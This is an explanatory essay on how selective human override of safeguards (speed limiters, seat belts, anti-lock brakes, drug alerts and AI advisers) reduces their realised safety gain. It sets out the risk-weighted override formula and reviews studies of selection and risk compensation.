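# Whether Selective Human Override Erases the Safety Gains of AI Assistance

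## What selective override is and how much safety it can cost

Some cars have a speed limiter that cuts engine power when the driver tries to exceed the road's speed limit. It is called intelligent speed assistance, or ISA (older papers write "adaptation"), and the driver can switch it off with a button on the steering wheel. Suppose that ISA would prevent 30% of crashes if every driver left it on, and that one driver in five switches it off for good. The loss is a fifth of the benefit only if the drivers who switch it off are as safe as those who leave it on. That is doubtful, because people who like to speed have the most reason to switch it off. Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, lent such a car to eight drivers and found that those who sped the most tended to use the limiter the least.

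Many other protections have the same weakness. A doctor can click past a warning that two drugs interact, a judge can release a defendant whom a risk algorithm rates as dangerous, and a programmer can tell an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to stop asking for permission before it acts. Designers usually have good reasons to allow overrides, since machines make mistakes and people resent machines they cannot overrule. How much safety is lost depends on who overrides the protection and when.

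A *safeguard* is a device or program that warns, advises or intervenes to prevent harm. An *override* is any act by which a person stops a safeguard from taking effect, either for one decision or by switching it off. The *override rate* is the share of warnings, decisions, distance or time in which people override. Readers need to know which of these a published figure counts, because the rates can differ. If a driver turns off a speed limiter on one trip in ten, and that trip is the longest, the override rate is higher by distance than by trips. Override is *selective* when its rate varies across people or situations in a way related to risk. The *full-use gain* is the harm a safeguard would prevent if nobody overrode it, and the *realised gain* is the harm it prevents in practice, when some people do.

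The idea comes from road safety, where in 1985 the traffic researcher Leonard Evans coined the term *selective recruitment* for the finding that safer drivers are the first to take up seat belts. Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter from Evans's book on traffic safety, distinguishes the "when-used" effectiveness of a belt from its "field" effectiveness, meaning the fall in deaths among a whole population of drivers, some of whom do not buckle up. These correspond to the full-use gain and the realised gain, respectively. The arithmetic is the same whether people choose to put on a belt or to turn off a limiter.

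### Risky people and risky moments

Selection can occur between people, when those who override are in general the riskier ones. Overconfidence is enough to produce this pattern, even without recklessness. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment in which 732 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of them also saw an estimate from an AI model that was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing the estimate raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of 65.5%, but 68% of those who saw it would have done better by always copying it. Most participants overrated their own accuracy, and the more confident ones lost more accuracy on the photographs where the AI was right, because they did not follow it.

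The people who were worst at the task, and so had the most to gain from the adviser, were also among the worst judges of their own ability. They still gained more than the stronger participants, but selective override limited their gain. The adviser narrowed the spread in performance between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had known exactly how good they were.

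Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Average accuracy rose only slightly with AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. When Martin left confidence out of the analysis, the less accurate radiologists' advantage halved and narrowly missed statistical significance. This would happen if less accurate radiologists also tended to judge their own accuracy poorly, which would hide part of their advantage. Neither experiment counted overrides directly, and the radiologist results are associations, but the findings suggest one way that the people who most need advice could come to override it.

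The same driver may also override the limiter only at certain times, leaving it on in town and switching it off on an empty road. Jamson's drivers had it engaged for roughly 60% of their driving time, but for only about 30% on a rural stretch where the limit had just dropped to 48 km/h and traffic pressed from behind, and they did speed there. Seat belts are an older example. Science Serving Society reports that, before American belt laws, drivers killed at night were only about 60% as likely to have been wearing a belt as those killed by day.

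That last figure also shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of selection apart. Some night drivers also drive during the day, while others are different people. Separating the effect of the more dangerous hour from the difference in drivers requires following the same individuals through safe and dangerous situations, which a count of belts in wrecked cars doesn't do. The distinction matters in practice because each person's average override rate can look harmless even when every one of them overrides at the worst time.

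### Risk compensation and appropriate override

In selection, a driver who switches off the speed limiter and speeds would also have sped in a car without one, so the limiter fails to help but does no harm. In *risk compensation*, by contrast, people take more risk because they feel protected. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of how near people stand to a masked partner, defines risk compensation as a pair of behaviours that have opposite effects on the same danger, where the protective behaviour causes the dangerous one. The definition does not specify how much of the protection survives, and in the mask study the compensation was at best partial. Risk homeostasis, a separate and stronger hypothesis, holds that people act to keep their perceived risk, which may differ from the actual risk, at a preferred level.

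Evans put the whole range of responses on one scale. In Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) the formula is

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change,

where the expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody altered their behaviour, and f measures the response. At f = 0 people carry on as before. Between 0 and −1 they use up part of the improvement, at −1 all of it, and below −1 the measure makes matters worse. A positive f means that people became more careful as well.

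A 1976 experiment illustrates the middle of the scale. Evans and a colleague had drivers pull out in front of an oncoming car, with their own car set to accelerate either briskly or slowly. The brisk setting added 0.50 seconds to the physical safety margin, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which removed about three quarters of the added margin. That corresponds to an f of roughly −0.74, at least if one measures safety by the margin.

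The chapter's example for the far end of the scale is a count at 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings. Relative to the number of people who used them, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians on the painted crossings. The proposed explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. However, if slower or less attentive walkers sought out the painted crossings, part of the difference would be due to selection. Evans similarly objected that the term "risk compensation" names an explanation before anyone has established it. He preferred "human behavior feedback", which did not catch on.

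An *appropriate override* is one that reviewers or outcomes show to have been right. It removes a safeguard's mistake instead of its protection. For example, a limiter with an out-of-date map may hold a car to 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 80, or a drug alert may fire for a combination that the patient has taken safely for years. A high override rate may therefore mean either that risky people are escaping the safeguard or that the safeguard often intervenes when it shouldn't.

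### The share of the gain that selection removes

The cost of selection follows from a short calculation. Let rᵢ be the harm to expect from person i over some period without the safeguard, and let oᵢ be that person's override rate, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Suppose that the safeguard, while it is working, cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion E. Then

full-use gain = E × Σ rᵢ

realised gain = E × Σ (1 − oᵢ) rᵢ

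where Σ means the sum over all the people. The difference between the two lines is E × Σ oᵢrᵢ. Dividing it by the full-use gain gives the share of that gain which overrides remove:

**L = Σ oᵢrᵢ / Σ rᵢ**

The effectiveness E has cancelled out, so the share is the same for a strong safeguard and a weak one. L is a *risk-weighted override rate*: an ordinary override rate counts everyone equally, while L counts each person in proportion to their risk. An equivalent way to write it is

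L = average override rate + (covariance of override and risk ÷ average risk),

where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If override has nothing to do with risk, the second term is zero and the ordinary rate is the right answer. If cautious people override most, perhaps because they feel they have no need of the device, the loss is smaller than the ordinary rate suggests.

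For a quick estimate it helps to divide people into two groups. A share q always overrides, the rest never do, and the overriders have k times the others' risk. The formula becomes

L = qk / (qk + 1 − q).

In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, 80 have one crash each over some long period and 20 have three each, for a total of 140 crashes. A limiter that cuts risk by 30% would prevent 42 of these if everyone left it on. If the 20 riskier drivers switch it off, it prevents only 24, which is 30% of the other drivers' 80 crashes. Overrides by 20% of drivers therefore eliminate 43% of the full-use safety gain (18 of 42 crashes). The table compares this case with others, and its last column shows how much riskier the overriders would have to become to wipe out the remaining gain, which is discussed below.

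| Share who override (q) | Their risk relative to others (k) | Share of full-use gain lost (L) | Fall in total harm, if the safeguard cuts risk by 30% | Rise in overriders' risk that would erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18% | 24.5% | 135% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 24.0% | 120% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% | 17.1% | 40% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 7.5% | 10% |

The same formula also covers drivers who override only at certain moments, with q as the share of distance rather than of people. A driver who turns the limiter off for 10% of the distance, on roads where each kilometre is five times as dangerous as elsewhere, loses 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of the protection.

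But k should not be held fixed while q changes. Science Serving Society describes the reasoning for belts by lining up all drivers from the most to the least willing to wear one, with crash risk rising along the line. Pressure to comply persuades the most willing first, so those who still refuse are, on average, riskier than before. In the example of 100 drivers, suppose that ten of the twenty overriders have 1.5 crashes each and the other ten have 4.5, for the same total of 60. If a campaign persuades the lower-risk ten to leave the limiter on, the override rate halves from 20% to 10%, but the loss falls only from 43% to 32%.

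These results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the safeguard does not change behaviour, so overriders are exactly as risky as they would have been without it and users do not respond to its protection by going faster. The second is that the safeguard reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A speed limiter does not, since it does nothing for a driver who never exceeds the limit. If riskier people would get a larger proportional reduction, L understates the loss. For example, if the limiter would cut the overriders' risk by 40% and everyone else's by 20%, the loss in the main example rises from 43% to 60%. The formula also treats each person's harm as separate, although one limited car can slow down the cars behind it.

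Under these assumptions, every oᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and no risk is negative, so L cannot exceed 1. Selection alone can therefore shrink the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. It also cannot easily remove the whole gain, because L reaches 1 only if the people who always override carry all of the risk. Even if the twenty overriders were ten times as risky as the other drivers, the loss would be 71% of the gain.

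### What it would take to erase the gain

The remaining gain can vanish only if something adds harm. In the main example, the limiter still prevents 24 crashes among the eighty drivers who leave it on. To cancel that gain, the twenty overriders would have to cause 84 crashes instead of the 60 they caused before, making them 40% riskier than they were before the limiter existed. In general, the required increase is E × (1 − L) / L, which gives the last column of the table. If half the drivers override and are three times as risky as the others, a 10% increase in their risk would erase the remaining gain, while in the mildest case the overriders' risk would have to more than double.

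It is not obvious why overriders would become riskier. Risk compensation comes from feeling protected, and they have just switched the protection off. They might still become riskier if they forget that it is off, or if their skills faded while it was on. Compensation seems more plausible among the eighty who keep the limiter and trust it. To cancel the gain by themselves, they would have to raise their underlying risk by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The match with the 43% loss is a coincidence.

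Selection and compensation can of course occur together, and then they multiply. If f is the response relative to the gain that selection has already reduced, then

realised gain = (1 + f) × (1 − L) × full-use gain.

With L at 43% and an f of −0.5, the limiter prevents 12 crashes out of a possible 42.

This makes it easy to mistake selective override for worse driving. Suppose that an analyst knows from track tests that the limiter cuts risk by 30% and expects it to prevent 42 crashes, but it prevents 24, even though nobody has changed how they drive. If the analyst forgets about overrides, they will compute an f of −0.43 and wrongly report that drivers used up almost half of the benefit by driving worse. If they account for overrides but assume these are random, they will expect 34 prevented crashes and still have a shortfall to explain. Disputes over seat-belt laws centered on the same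 question of whether a shortfall came from selective use or from worse driving.

### When an override costs nothing

Weighting by risk is a stand-in. What matters in the end is the harm that the safeguard would have prevented in the case where somebody overrode it. Write bᵢ for that benefit, and let i stand for a single warning or decision as readily as for a person. The loss is then

L = Σ oᵢbᵢ / Σ bᵢ.

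When the proportional effect is the same for everyone, bᵢ equals E × rᵢ and the new formula reduces to the earlier one. The new formula doesn't need that assumption, and it also handles false alarms. A warning that would have prevented nothing has a benefit of zero, so overriding it adds nothing to the numerator.

In a hypothetical set of 100 drug alerts, ten are true, and each true alert prevents one injury if the doctor heeds it. A doctor who dismisses all 90 false alerts and one true one has an override rate of 91% and loses 10% of the safety gain. A doctor who dismisses 45 alerts, including all ten true ones, has an override rate of 45% and loses the entire gain.

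Jamson's road trial shows a milder version of this. When drivers had the limiter off, they were mostly below the speed limit anyway, and they exceeded it for only about a tenth of their total driving time. Having the limiter off therefore usually caused no immediate loss of safety, so the share of time it was off would exaggerate the loss.

Some benefits are negative, because obeying a mistaken safeguard can do harm. Suppose that ten of the false alerts would each cause a fifth of an injury if the doctor obeyed, say by stopping a drug that the patient needs. Full obedience then prevents ten injuries and causes two, a net gain of eight. A doctor who overrides exactly those ten alerts prevents ten injuries and causes none, so L is −25%, meaning that selective override gives a larger benefit than full obedience. But a doctor who obeys the harmful alerts and dismisses the useful ones ends up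 with two more injuries than if there had been no alerts. The floor described above therefore holds only where the safeguard itself never does harm. Where it can, a bad enough choice of what to override will make the total benefit negative, even without risk compensation.

People do not reliably choose the right moments to override. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people in Switzerland predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Some had to accept a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, while 184 could adjust it. These 184 intervened less often when the recommendation was badly wrong than when it was nearly right, and they tended to make smaller changes to the bad ones. Their adjustments made the predictions worse. The task was unfamiliar to the participants and they got no feedback, so an experienced doctor or driver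 might do better. Still, it is unsafe to assume that people override a safeguard mainly when it is wrong.

### Two ways of measuring a safeguard's effect

Researchers can estimate a safeguard's effect by comparing everyone who received it with everyone who did not, regardless of who used it, or by comparing people who use it with people who do not. The two methods may give very different results.

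A second town with the same mix of 100 drivers but no limiters would have 140 crashes. The first town, where twenty drivers switched theirs off, has 116. The difference of 24 crashes, or 17%, is the realised gain. Measuring it doesn't require recording who overrode, because the total already includes the overriders' crashes. Within the first town, the eighty users have 56 crashes, or 0.7 each, and the twenty overriders have three each, so users crash 77% less often. That comparison overstates the limiter's effect, which is a 17% reduction in crashes across the town and a 30% reduction for a driver who leaves it on. Most of the difference between users and overriders existed before the limiters were installed. If the limiter had no effect, users would still have crashed 67% less often than overriders.

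The Coronary Drug Project provides a real version of the dummy-box case. In the late 1960s, this American trial enrolled men who had already had a heart attack, and 2,787 of them received a placebo. Those who took it faithfully died less often over five years than those who did not. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) puts the original gap at 10.9 percentage points. An inert pill could hardly have caused that gap. It appeared even though the organisers had already screened every man in the trial for diligence, with a two-month test that required him to take at least 80% of his pills.

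In 1980, statistical adjustment for the men's health could not remove the difference, and many researchers concluded that such comparisons were hopeless. Murray and Hernán adjusted for 39 characteristics at the start and for changes in the men's health and habits during the trial. Their main estimate of the gap fell to almost exactly zero, though with a margin of error of more than twelve points either way. Researchers can therefore correct a comparison of users with non-users if they have measured nearly everything that separates the two groups, but road-safety data are seldom close to that complete.

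Trial statisticians have names for both approaches. An "intention to treat" analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group. The review *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* describes the result as "use-effectiveness", the effect of a policy of prescribing the treatment, rather than "method-effectiveness", the effect on a patient who takes it. An "as-treated" analysis compares those who took the treatment with those who did not. Its main problem, according to another review, *Statistical Methods for Adjusting Estimates of Treatment Effectiveness for Patient Nonadherence*, is that these two groups are unlikely to be comparable. Excluding patients who did not follow the protocol does not solve this problem, because it can upset the balance created by random assignment.

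Cars offer an example of each. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, compares cars that left the factory with a feature against cars that left without it. PARTS had no data on whether the feature was on at the time of a crash, but estimating the realised gain doesn't require it. The finding that automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% already counts any drivers who had turned the braking off. The method is weaker than a randomised trial because buyers choose their cars, and those who pay for newer safety equipment may drive differently. The analysts adjusted for characteristics of drivers, vehicles and roads, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

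Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of the company's supervised self-driving system, relies mainly on the other kind of comparison. It compares collision rates with the system engaged and in manual driving, separately for each type of road. The selection here is largely in when drivers use the system. If they take over in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, those harder kilometres count as manual driving, and the system looks safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges "potential selection effects" of this sort, since it cannot adjust for weather, time of day or traffic density, and cautions against treating the figures as causal estimates.

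Comparing all drivers in the first town with all drivers in the second can also give the limiter's effect on its users, if there is a record of who overrode it. The second town, without limiters, had 140 crashes. The overriders in the first town had 60. If they drove as they would have without a limiter, the other eighty drivers would have had 140 − 60 = 80 crashes without it. They had 56, which is 30% fewer and matches the limiter's true effect on its users. This calculation needs a comparison group with the same mix of people, and it fails if switching the limiter off changed how the overriders drove.

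## Seat belts and anti-lock brakes

People override a seat belt by not fastening it. The United States required cars to have seat belts in the 1960s, but until the mid-1980s only about 14% of people wore them. New York required drivers to buckle up from December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. Four national estimates in Science Serving Society put the fall in deaths among the people the laws covered at 6% to 9%, well short of the enormous reduction some advocates had promised. Researchers have proposed both selection and risk compensation as explanations for the shortfall.

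### How much riskier unbelted drivers were

To measure selection, Leonard Evans needed to know how much more often unbelted drivers crashed. He and other researchers photographed approaching cars in Michigan, noted whether each driver wore a belt, and used the number plate to find the owner's record of crashes and traffic violations. They dropped cases where the driver in the photograph did not match the owner's age or sex. Four of Evans's seven estimates come from these records, and the other three come from the national register of fatal crashes. For one of those three, he counted the pedestrians killed in daylight by belted and unbelted drivers. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so any difference must come from how, where or how much the two groups drive.

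In the estimates, unbelted drivers crashed or broke traffic laws 28% to 86% more often than belted drivers, with an average of 53%. The three lowest estimates came from essentially two-vehicle crashes, in which a careful driver may crash because of someone else's mistake. The average therefore probably understates the difference in how safely the two groups drove.

### Why the effect on deaths looked small

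Evans's 1987 model lines up drivers from the most to the least willing to wear a belt, and assumes that crash risk rises with the square of a driver's place in the line. If the most willing share u of drivers wear belts, they carry this share of the total crash risk:

G(u) = u(1 + cu²) / (1 + c)

Belts that cut a wearer's risk of death by a proportion E then reduce deaths by E × G(u), compared with nobody wearing them. (In the loss formula given earlier, G is 1 − L.) Evans derived the constant c, about 0.47, from the 53% difference in risk at a time when 14% of drivers wore belts. At that value, the least willing driver is 2.4 times as risky as the most willing.

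Without selection, deaths would fall by E × u. Evans took belts to be 41% effective, and at that value the two predictions never differ by more than 5 percentage points (5.3 if belts are 43% effective). The gap is widest when 58% of drivers wear belts, where the model predicts an 18.6% fall in deaths instead of 23.7%.

A 53% difference in risk has so small an effect partly because 86% of drivers were unbelted when Evans measured it. The unbelted were therefore only about 5% riskier than the average driver. Belts also save fewer than half of the people who would otherwise die, which reduces the effect of any error about who wears them. The gap between unbelted drivers' share of the risk and their share of all drivers is widest, at 13 points, when they are 42% of drivers and carry 55% of the risk. Even then, belts would prevent only 41% of the deaths involved. The gap closes at very low and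 very high rates of use, when nearly all drivers make the same choice.

Selection removes a fifth of the benefit that one would expect from seat belts without it, and almost a third at 14% use. The 5.3% figure is smaller because it is a share of all deaths, not of that expected benefit.

Selection can also make a belt law more effective than a calculation that treats all drivers alike would suggest. When a law raises use from 40% to 90%, as Britain's did in 1983, many of the new wearers are riskier drivers. The model then predicts a 26% fall in deaths, compared with 25% if all drivers were alike. In America, belt use was much lower before the laws, and the new wearers were safer drivers.

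### The last drivers to buckle up

Evans had measured the difference in risk at only one rate of belt use, so most of his curve was an assumption. Later evidence suggests that the curve may rise too gently at high rates of belt use. Dee (1998), in *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status*, combined roadside counts of belt use with a large health survey covering 1985 to 1993. Dee found that the laws raised belt use least among men, young people and people who drank alcohol, the groups most likely to crash.

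Researchers used Japanese records from 1979 to 2001 to compare several models of how driver deaths should change as more people wear seat belts. An exponential model fit best for every set of death records they used. In that model, the highest-risk drivers start wearing belts only once use among other motorists is already high. But much else changed on Japanese roads over those two decades, and the model could attribute some of the effects of those changes to belt use. Dee's comparison of groups living under the same laws is less open to this objection.

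How steeply the curve rises matters most when nearly everyone complies. In Evans's model, when 90% of drivers wear belts, the other 10% account for about 15% of the crash risk. If they were three times as risky as belted drivers, they would account for 25%, and 90% use would achieve only three quarters of the safety gain from full use.

### Two opposite errors in crash records

These calculations assume that a belt's effectiveness in a crash is known. Selection makes that hard to measure too, and can bias the estimate in either direction.

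Evans examined American crash records that estimate how much each car's speed changed on impact. Drivers in more severe crashes were less likely to be wearing a belt, so an analysis that ignores severity overstates the benefit of belts. In these data, belts appear to prevent 60% of injuries when severity is ignored, but the figure is 40% once it is taken into account.

The economists Levitt and Porter (1999) explain in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* that using only records of fatal crashes produces the opposite error. The main American register includes a crash only if somebody dies, so it omits crashes in which a belt saved the one person who would have died, but includes every crash in which a belted person died. Almost 90% of the crashes in the register involve a single death, so the distortion is large.

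Levitt and Porter solved this by keeping only people in two-vehicle crashes in which somebody in the *other* vehicle had died. Such a crash is in the register whether or not the person under study survives, so belts no longer affect which cases the analyst sees. In the full sample of about 40,000 people, from crashes between 1994 and 1997, belts seemed to cut the risk of death for people in cars by 20% to 35%. In the restricted sample of about 20,000, the estimates for cars and larger vehicles ranged from 50% to 76%.

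The method still requires belted and unbelted people in the restricted sample to have had equally severe crashes, after adjustment for factors such as age, driving record, time of day and speed limit. The corrected figures are too high if unbelted people had harder crashes, as in Evans's data, and too low if belts encouraged people to drive faster and crash harder. Crashes that kill someone in the other car are also unusually violent, and Levitt and Porter warn that their result may not apply to other crashes.

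They nevertheless used an effectiveness of 60% to estimate that belts saved slightly more than 15,000 front-seat occupants in 1997, and would have saved almost 11,000 more if everyone had worn one. Non-use therefore lost about 42% of the gain possible with full use. Government estimates of belt use in those years ranged from 58% to 68%. If 58% of people wore belts, the 42% who didn't were no riskier than users, and selection added nothing to the loss. If 68% did, non-users must have been about one and a half times as risky as users. The ten-point range in estimated belt use is therefore wide enough to hide selection of the size that Evans measured.

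### Peltzman's argument

The economist Sam Peltzman proposed a different reason for disappointing results. In the 1960s, American regulators required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. These features make a crash less likely to kill the driver. Fast driving is then less dangerous for the driver but still saves as much time, so a driver who weighs the danger against the time saved will drive faster. The extra crashes harm people the equipment does not protect.

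Peltzman's 1975 results fitted this account. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that deaths among car occupants fell while deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists rose, leaving no overall reduction. A chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with his boldest summary, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman was more cautious in his 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". The general theory does not require added risk-taking to cancel the whole safety gain. Econlib compares it to the rule that people buy more of something when its price falls, which does not specify how much more.

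Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes how Peltzman compared trends in published death counts with economic and other variables. This method can show whether total deaths fell below what past trends would predict, but it cannot show that people with safer cars drove worse, because national totals mix them with people in older cars. Belts could not have contributed much to the expected fall anyway, because Evans's model predicts only a 4% drop in driver deaths when 14% of drivers wear them.

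Britain's law offered a better test, because belt use rose from 40% to 90% almost at once. Science Serving Society describes an analysis by two statisticians, Harvey and Durbin, that found the pattern Peltzman's theory predicts. Deaths fell by 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers, but rose by 27% among rear-seat passengers, whom the law did not cover, by 8% among pedestrians and by 13% among cyclists.

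However, the much larger counts that include serious injuries changed by +3%, −0.5% and +5% for the same three groups, all within the range of chance. More dangerous driving should have increased injuries as well as deaths, so Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to blame it for the rise in deaths. Part of the rise in the back seat may have come from passengers who moved there to avoid wearing a belt, which would itself be a form of override.

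Evans also objected that the compensation account requires belts to be implausibly effective. In his model, if severe crashes had become 27% more common, belts would need to be about 54% effective for driver deaths to fall by 18%. His own estimate was 41%, but Levitt and Porter later found a range that includes 54%. This objection is therefore weaker than it once seemed, and the injury counts are better evidence.

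About half of the American states repealed their motorcycle-helmet laws after 1976. If helmets had encouraged reckless riding, riders who stopped wearing them should have become more careful, and deaths should have risen less than the lost protection alone would predict. Evans calculated that the lost protection would raise deaths by 18%, but measured a rise of 25%. Other estimates range from about 7% to 40%, and nobody knew exactly how many riders wore helmets, so this is weak evidence against compensation.

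### A test with belt use in every state

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) is the most direct test of Peltzman's idea for seat belts. It uses data on belt use and road deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In Peltzman's theory, wearing a belt changes how people drive, so Cohen and Einav related deaths to belt use itself rather than only to whether a state had a belt law.

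Cohen and Einav found that a 1% increase in seat belt use went with a 0.05% fall in deaths among car occupants, after they removed fixed differences between states and changes common to the whole country. In a simple comparison across states, the same increase went with 0.11% more deaths. This may be because people buckle up more where roads are dangerous, and because a state may campaign for belts after a bad year.

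Cohen and Einav then used the belt laws as what economists call an instrument, to isolate the increase in belt use that resulted from the laws. The date of a law depends mostly on legislative politics, so this increase should have little to do with how dangerous the roads were becoming. They estimated that a 1% increase in use cut occupant deaths by 0.13%. The method fails if states passed laws in response to rising deaths, but Cohen and Einav looked for such a link and did not find one.

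To test for compensation, Cohen and Einav repeated the analysis for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They estimated that a 1% rise in belt use reduced deaths in this group by 0.04%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 0.28% fall to a 0.20% rise. The result is compatible with no compensation and also with a moderate amount. At the worst end of that range, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would increase deaths outside cars by about 5%, or some 270 a year. Cohen and Einav estimate that the same rise would save 1,500 to 3,000 occupants a year, even after counting any who die because belted people drive worse. Compensation of this size would reduce the gain but fall far short of erasing it.

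Some states let police stop a car just because someone in it is unbelted, which is called primary enforcement. In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, these laws were associated with about 8% more deaths outside cars, which did not fit their other results. The increase disappeared in another version, and they did not explain it.

Selective recruitment means that the riskiest drivers are the last to start wearing seat belts. If this happens, a rise in use from 80% to 90% should save more lives than a rise from 20% to 30%. The state data showed no sign of this, which seems to conflict with the Japanese models. But the average American state was still at 65% in 1998, so few states had reached the rates at which the highest-risk drivers would start wearing seat belts.

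### Why belt laws disappointed

A belt law can fall short of expectations because the drivers who buckle up in response are mostly safe already, or because drivers offset the protection by taking more risks. It may also have raised belt use by less than people think. Belt use was already climbing in the 1980s, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect by including people who would have buckled up without it.

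Dee separated these explanations by studying belt use before turning to deaths. He tracked belt use in each state over time and controlled for other changing influences. He found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated how much the laws increased belt use. Given the smaller, corrected increase, the modest fall in deaths was roughly what belts should produce, so he didn't need compensation to explain it. He then examined who had responded to the laws and found selection.

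Cohen and Einav's estimates support the correction. Laws with primary enforcement raised seat belt use by about 22 percentage points. The more common, weaker laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, raised it by about 11 points. Earlier evaluations had used a rise of 29 points, from 16% to 45%.

Evans's model roughly estimates how much each explanation contributes. The last row of the table uses a survey of 19 American cities, in which 33% of people wore belts in cities without a seat belt law and 50% in cities with one.

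| Assumed change in belt use | Who buckles up | Expected fall in deaths, belts 41% effective | Expected fall in deaths, belts 60% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% to 45% | All drivers equally risky | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| 16% to 45% | Safer drivers first | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| 33% to 50% | Safer drivers first | 6.5% | 10.1% |

The observed fall was 6% to 9%. If belts are 41% effective, selection and a smaller rise in use account for the whole shortfall. If they are 60% effective, a gap of one to four points remains, which compensation might explain. The cities with and without laws differed in other ways, so the last row is only a rough guide. Even so, any conclusion about compensation depends on how well belts work in a crash, and Evans disagrees with Levitt and Porter about that.

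Evans offered another explanation for the remaining gap between 9.7% and the actual result. Observers count belts by day, and fewer people wear them at night. When he assumed that true use was a tenth lower than the daytime counts, his predictions for 14 groups of occupants and places were all within two percentage points of the observed falls. A larger correction, also consistent with his night-time data, made most of the predictions too low, so the close match depends on the correction he chose. Lower use at night is also a form of selection, since fatal crashes are most frequent then.

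Drivers on a test track did not systematically change their speed when they put on or took off a seat belt. In field studies, people required by law to wear belts drove much as researchers would expect non-wearers to drive. Science Serving Society concludes that the response f for belts lies between −0.1 and +0.2, which means little or no change in driving.

### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops sooner. Drivers don't have to fasten anything to get this protection, so selection enters mainly through who buys the cars, and those buyers are not necessarily safer drivers. German insurers found that cars with ABS crashed more often than similar cars without it, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy it. Airbags attracted less risky drivers. In Levitt and Porter's data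 on fatal two-vehicle crashes, drivers with airbags were 19% less likely than those without to have been drinking, according to police.

A field experiment with Munich taxi drivers avoided this problem by randomly assigning them to cars with or without ABS. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the experiment as a test of risk homeostasis, which predicted that less cautious driving would cancel the benefit of ABS. The researchers recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

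An analysis of past German crashes had predicted that ABS in every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. Among the taxis, some types of crash became less common and others more common, but the total did not change. Drivers with ABS were less cautious on snow and ice than the better brakes justified. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. This problem also occurs with partial automation.

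Because drivers were assigned cars at random, differences between the groups should reflect the brakes and the drivers' response to them, rather than the kind of person who buys ABS. But the finding of "no net change" doesn't rule out a benefit of 10% or so, which is hard to detect in one fleet. The drivers were also professionals who spent long hours learning what their brakes could do. And crash counts don't measure severity. Science Serving Society notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were milder than those it prevented, so ABS probably still reduced total harm, though by less than engineers expected.

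American studies found less evidence that ABS changes how people drive. The road-safety regulator NHTSA lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, with ABS working in one month and conventional brakes in the other. Participants did not drive faster or brake harder with ABS. Comparing each driver with themselves removes selection as effectively as random assignment does, but the study used only six cars. In a roadside study, NHTSA measured the speeds of passing cars and looked up which had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant and could have reflected differences between the owners. Neither result contradicts the Munich findings outright, because drivers can become less attentive, or overconfident on ice, without raising their average speed.

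Compensation seems more plausible for brakes than for belts. Drivers can feel better brakes in ordinary driving and can respond by following more closely or braking later, whereas a belt has almost no noticeable effect until a crash.

### Evidence from other safeguards

Reviews of later research find compensation in some settings but little support for it as a general rule. Bicycle helmets have received the most attention. Of 23 studies, 18 found no evidence that wearing a helmet is associated with riskier cycling, three had mixed results, and the two that supported a link came from the same laboratory. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour. It also reports that people who choose to wear helmets often cycle more safely to begin with. This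 could hide some compensation in studies that only compare wearers with non-wearers.

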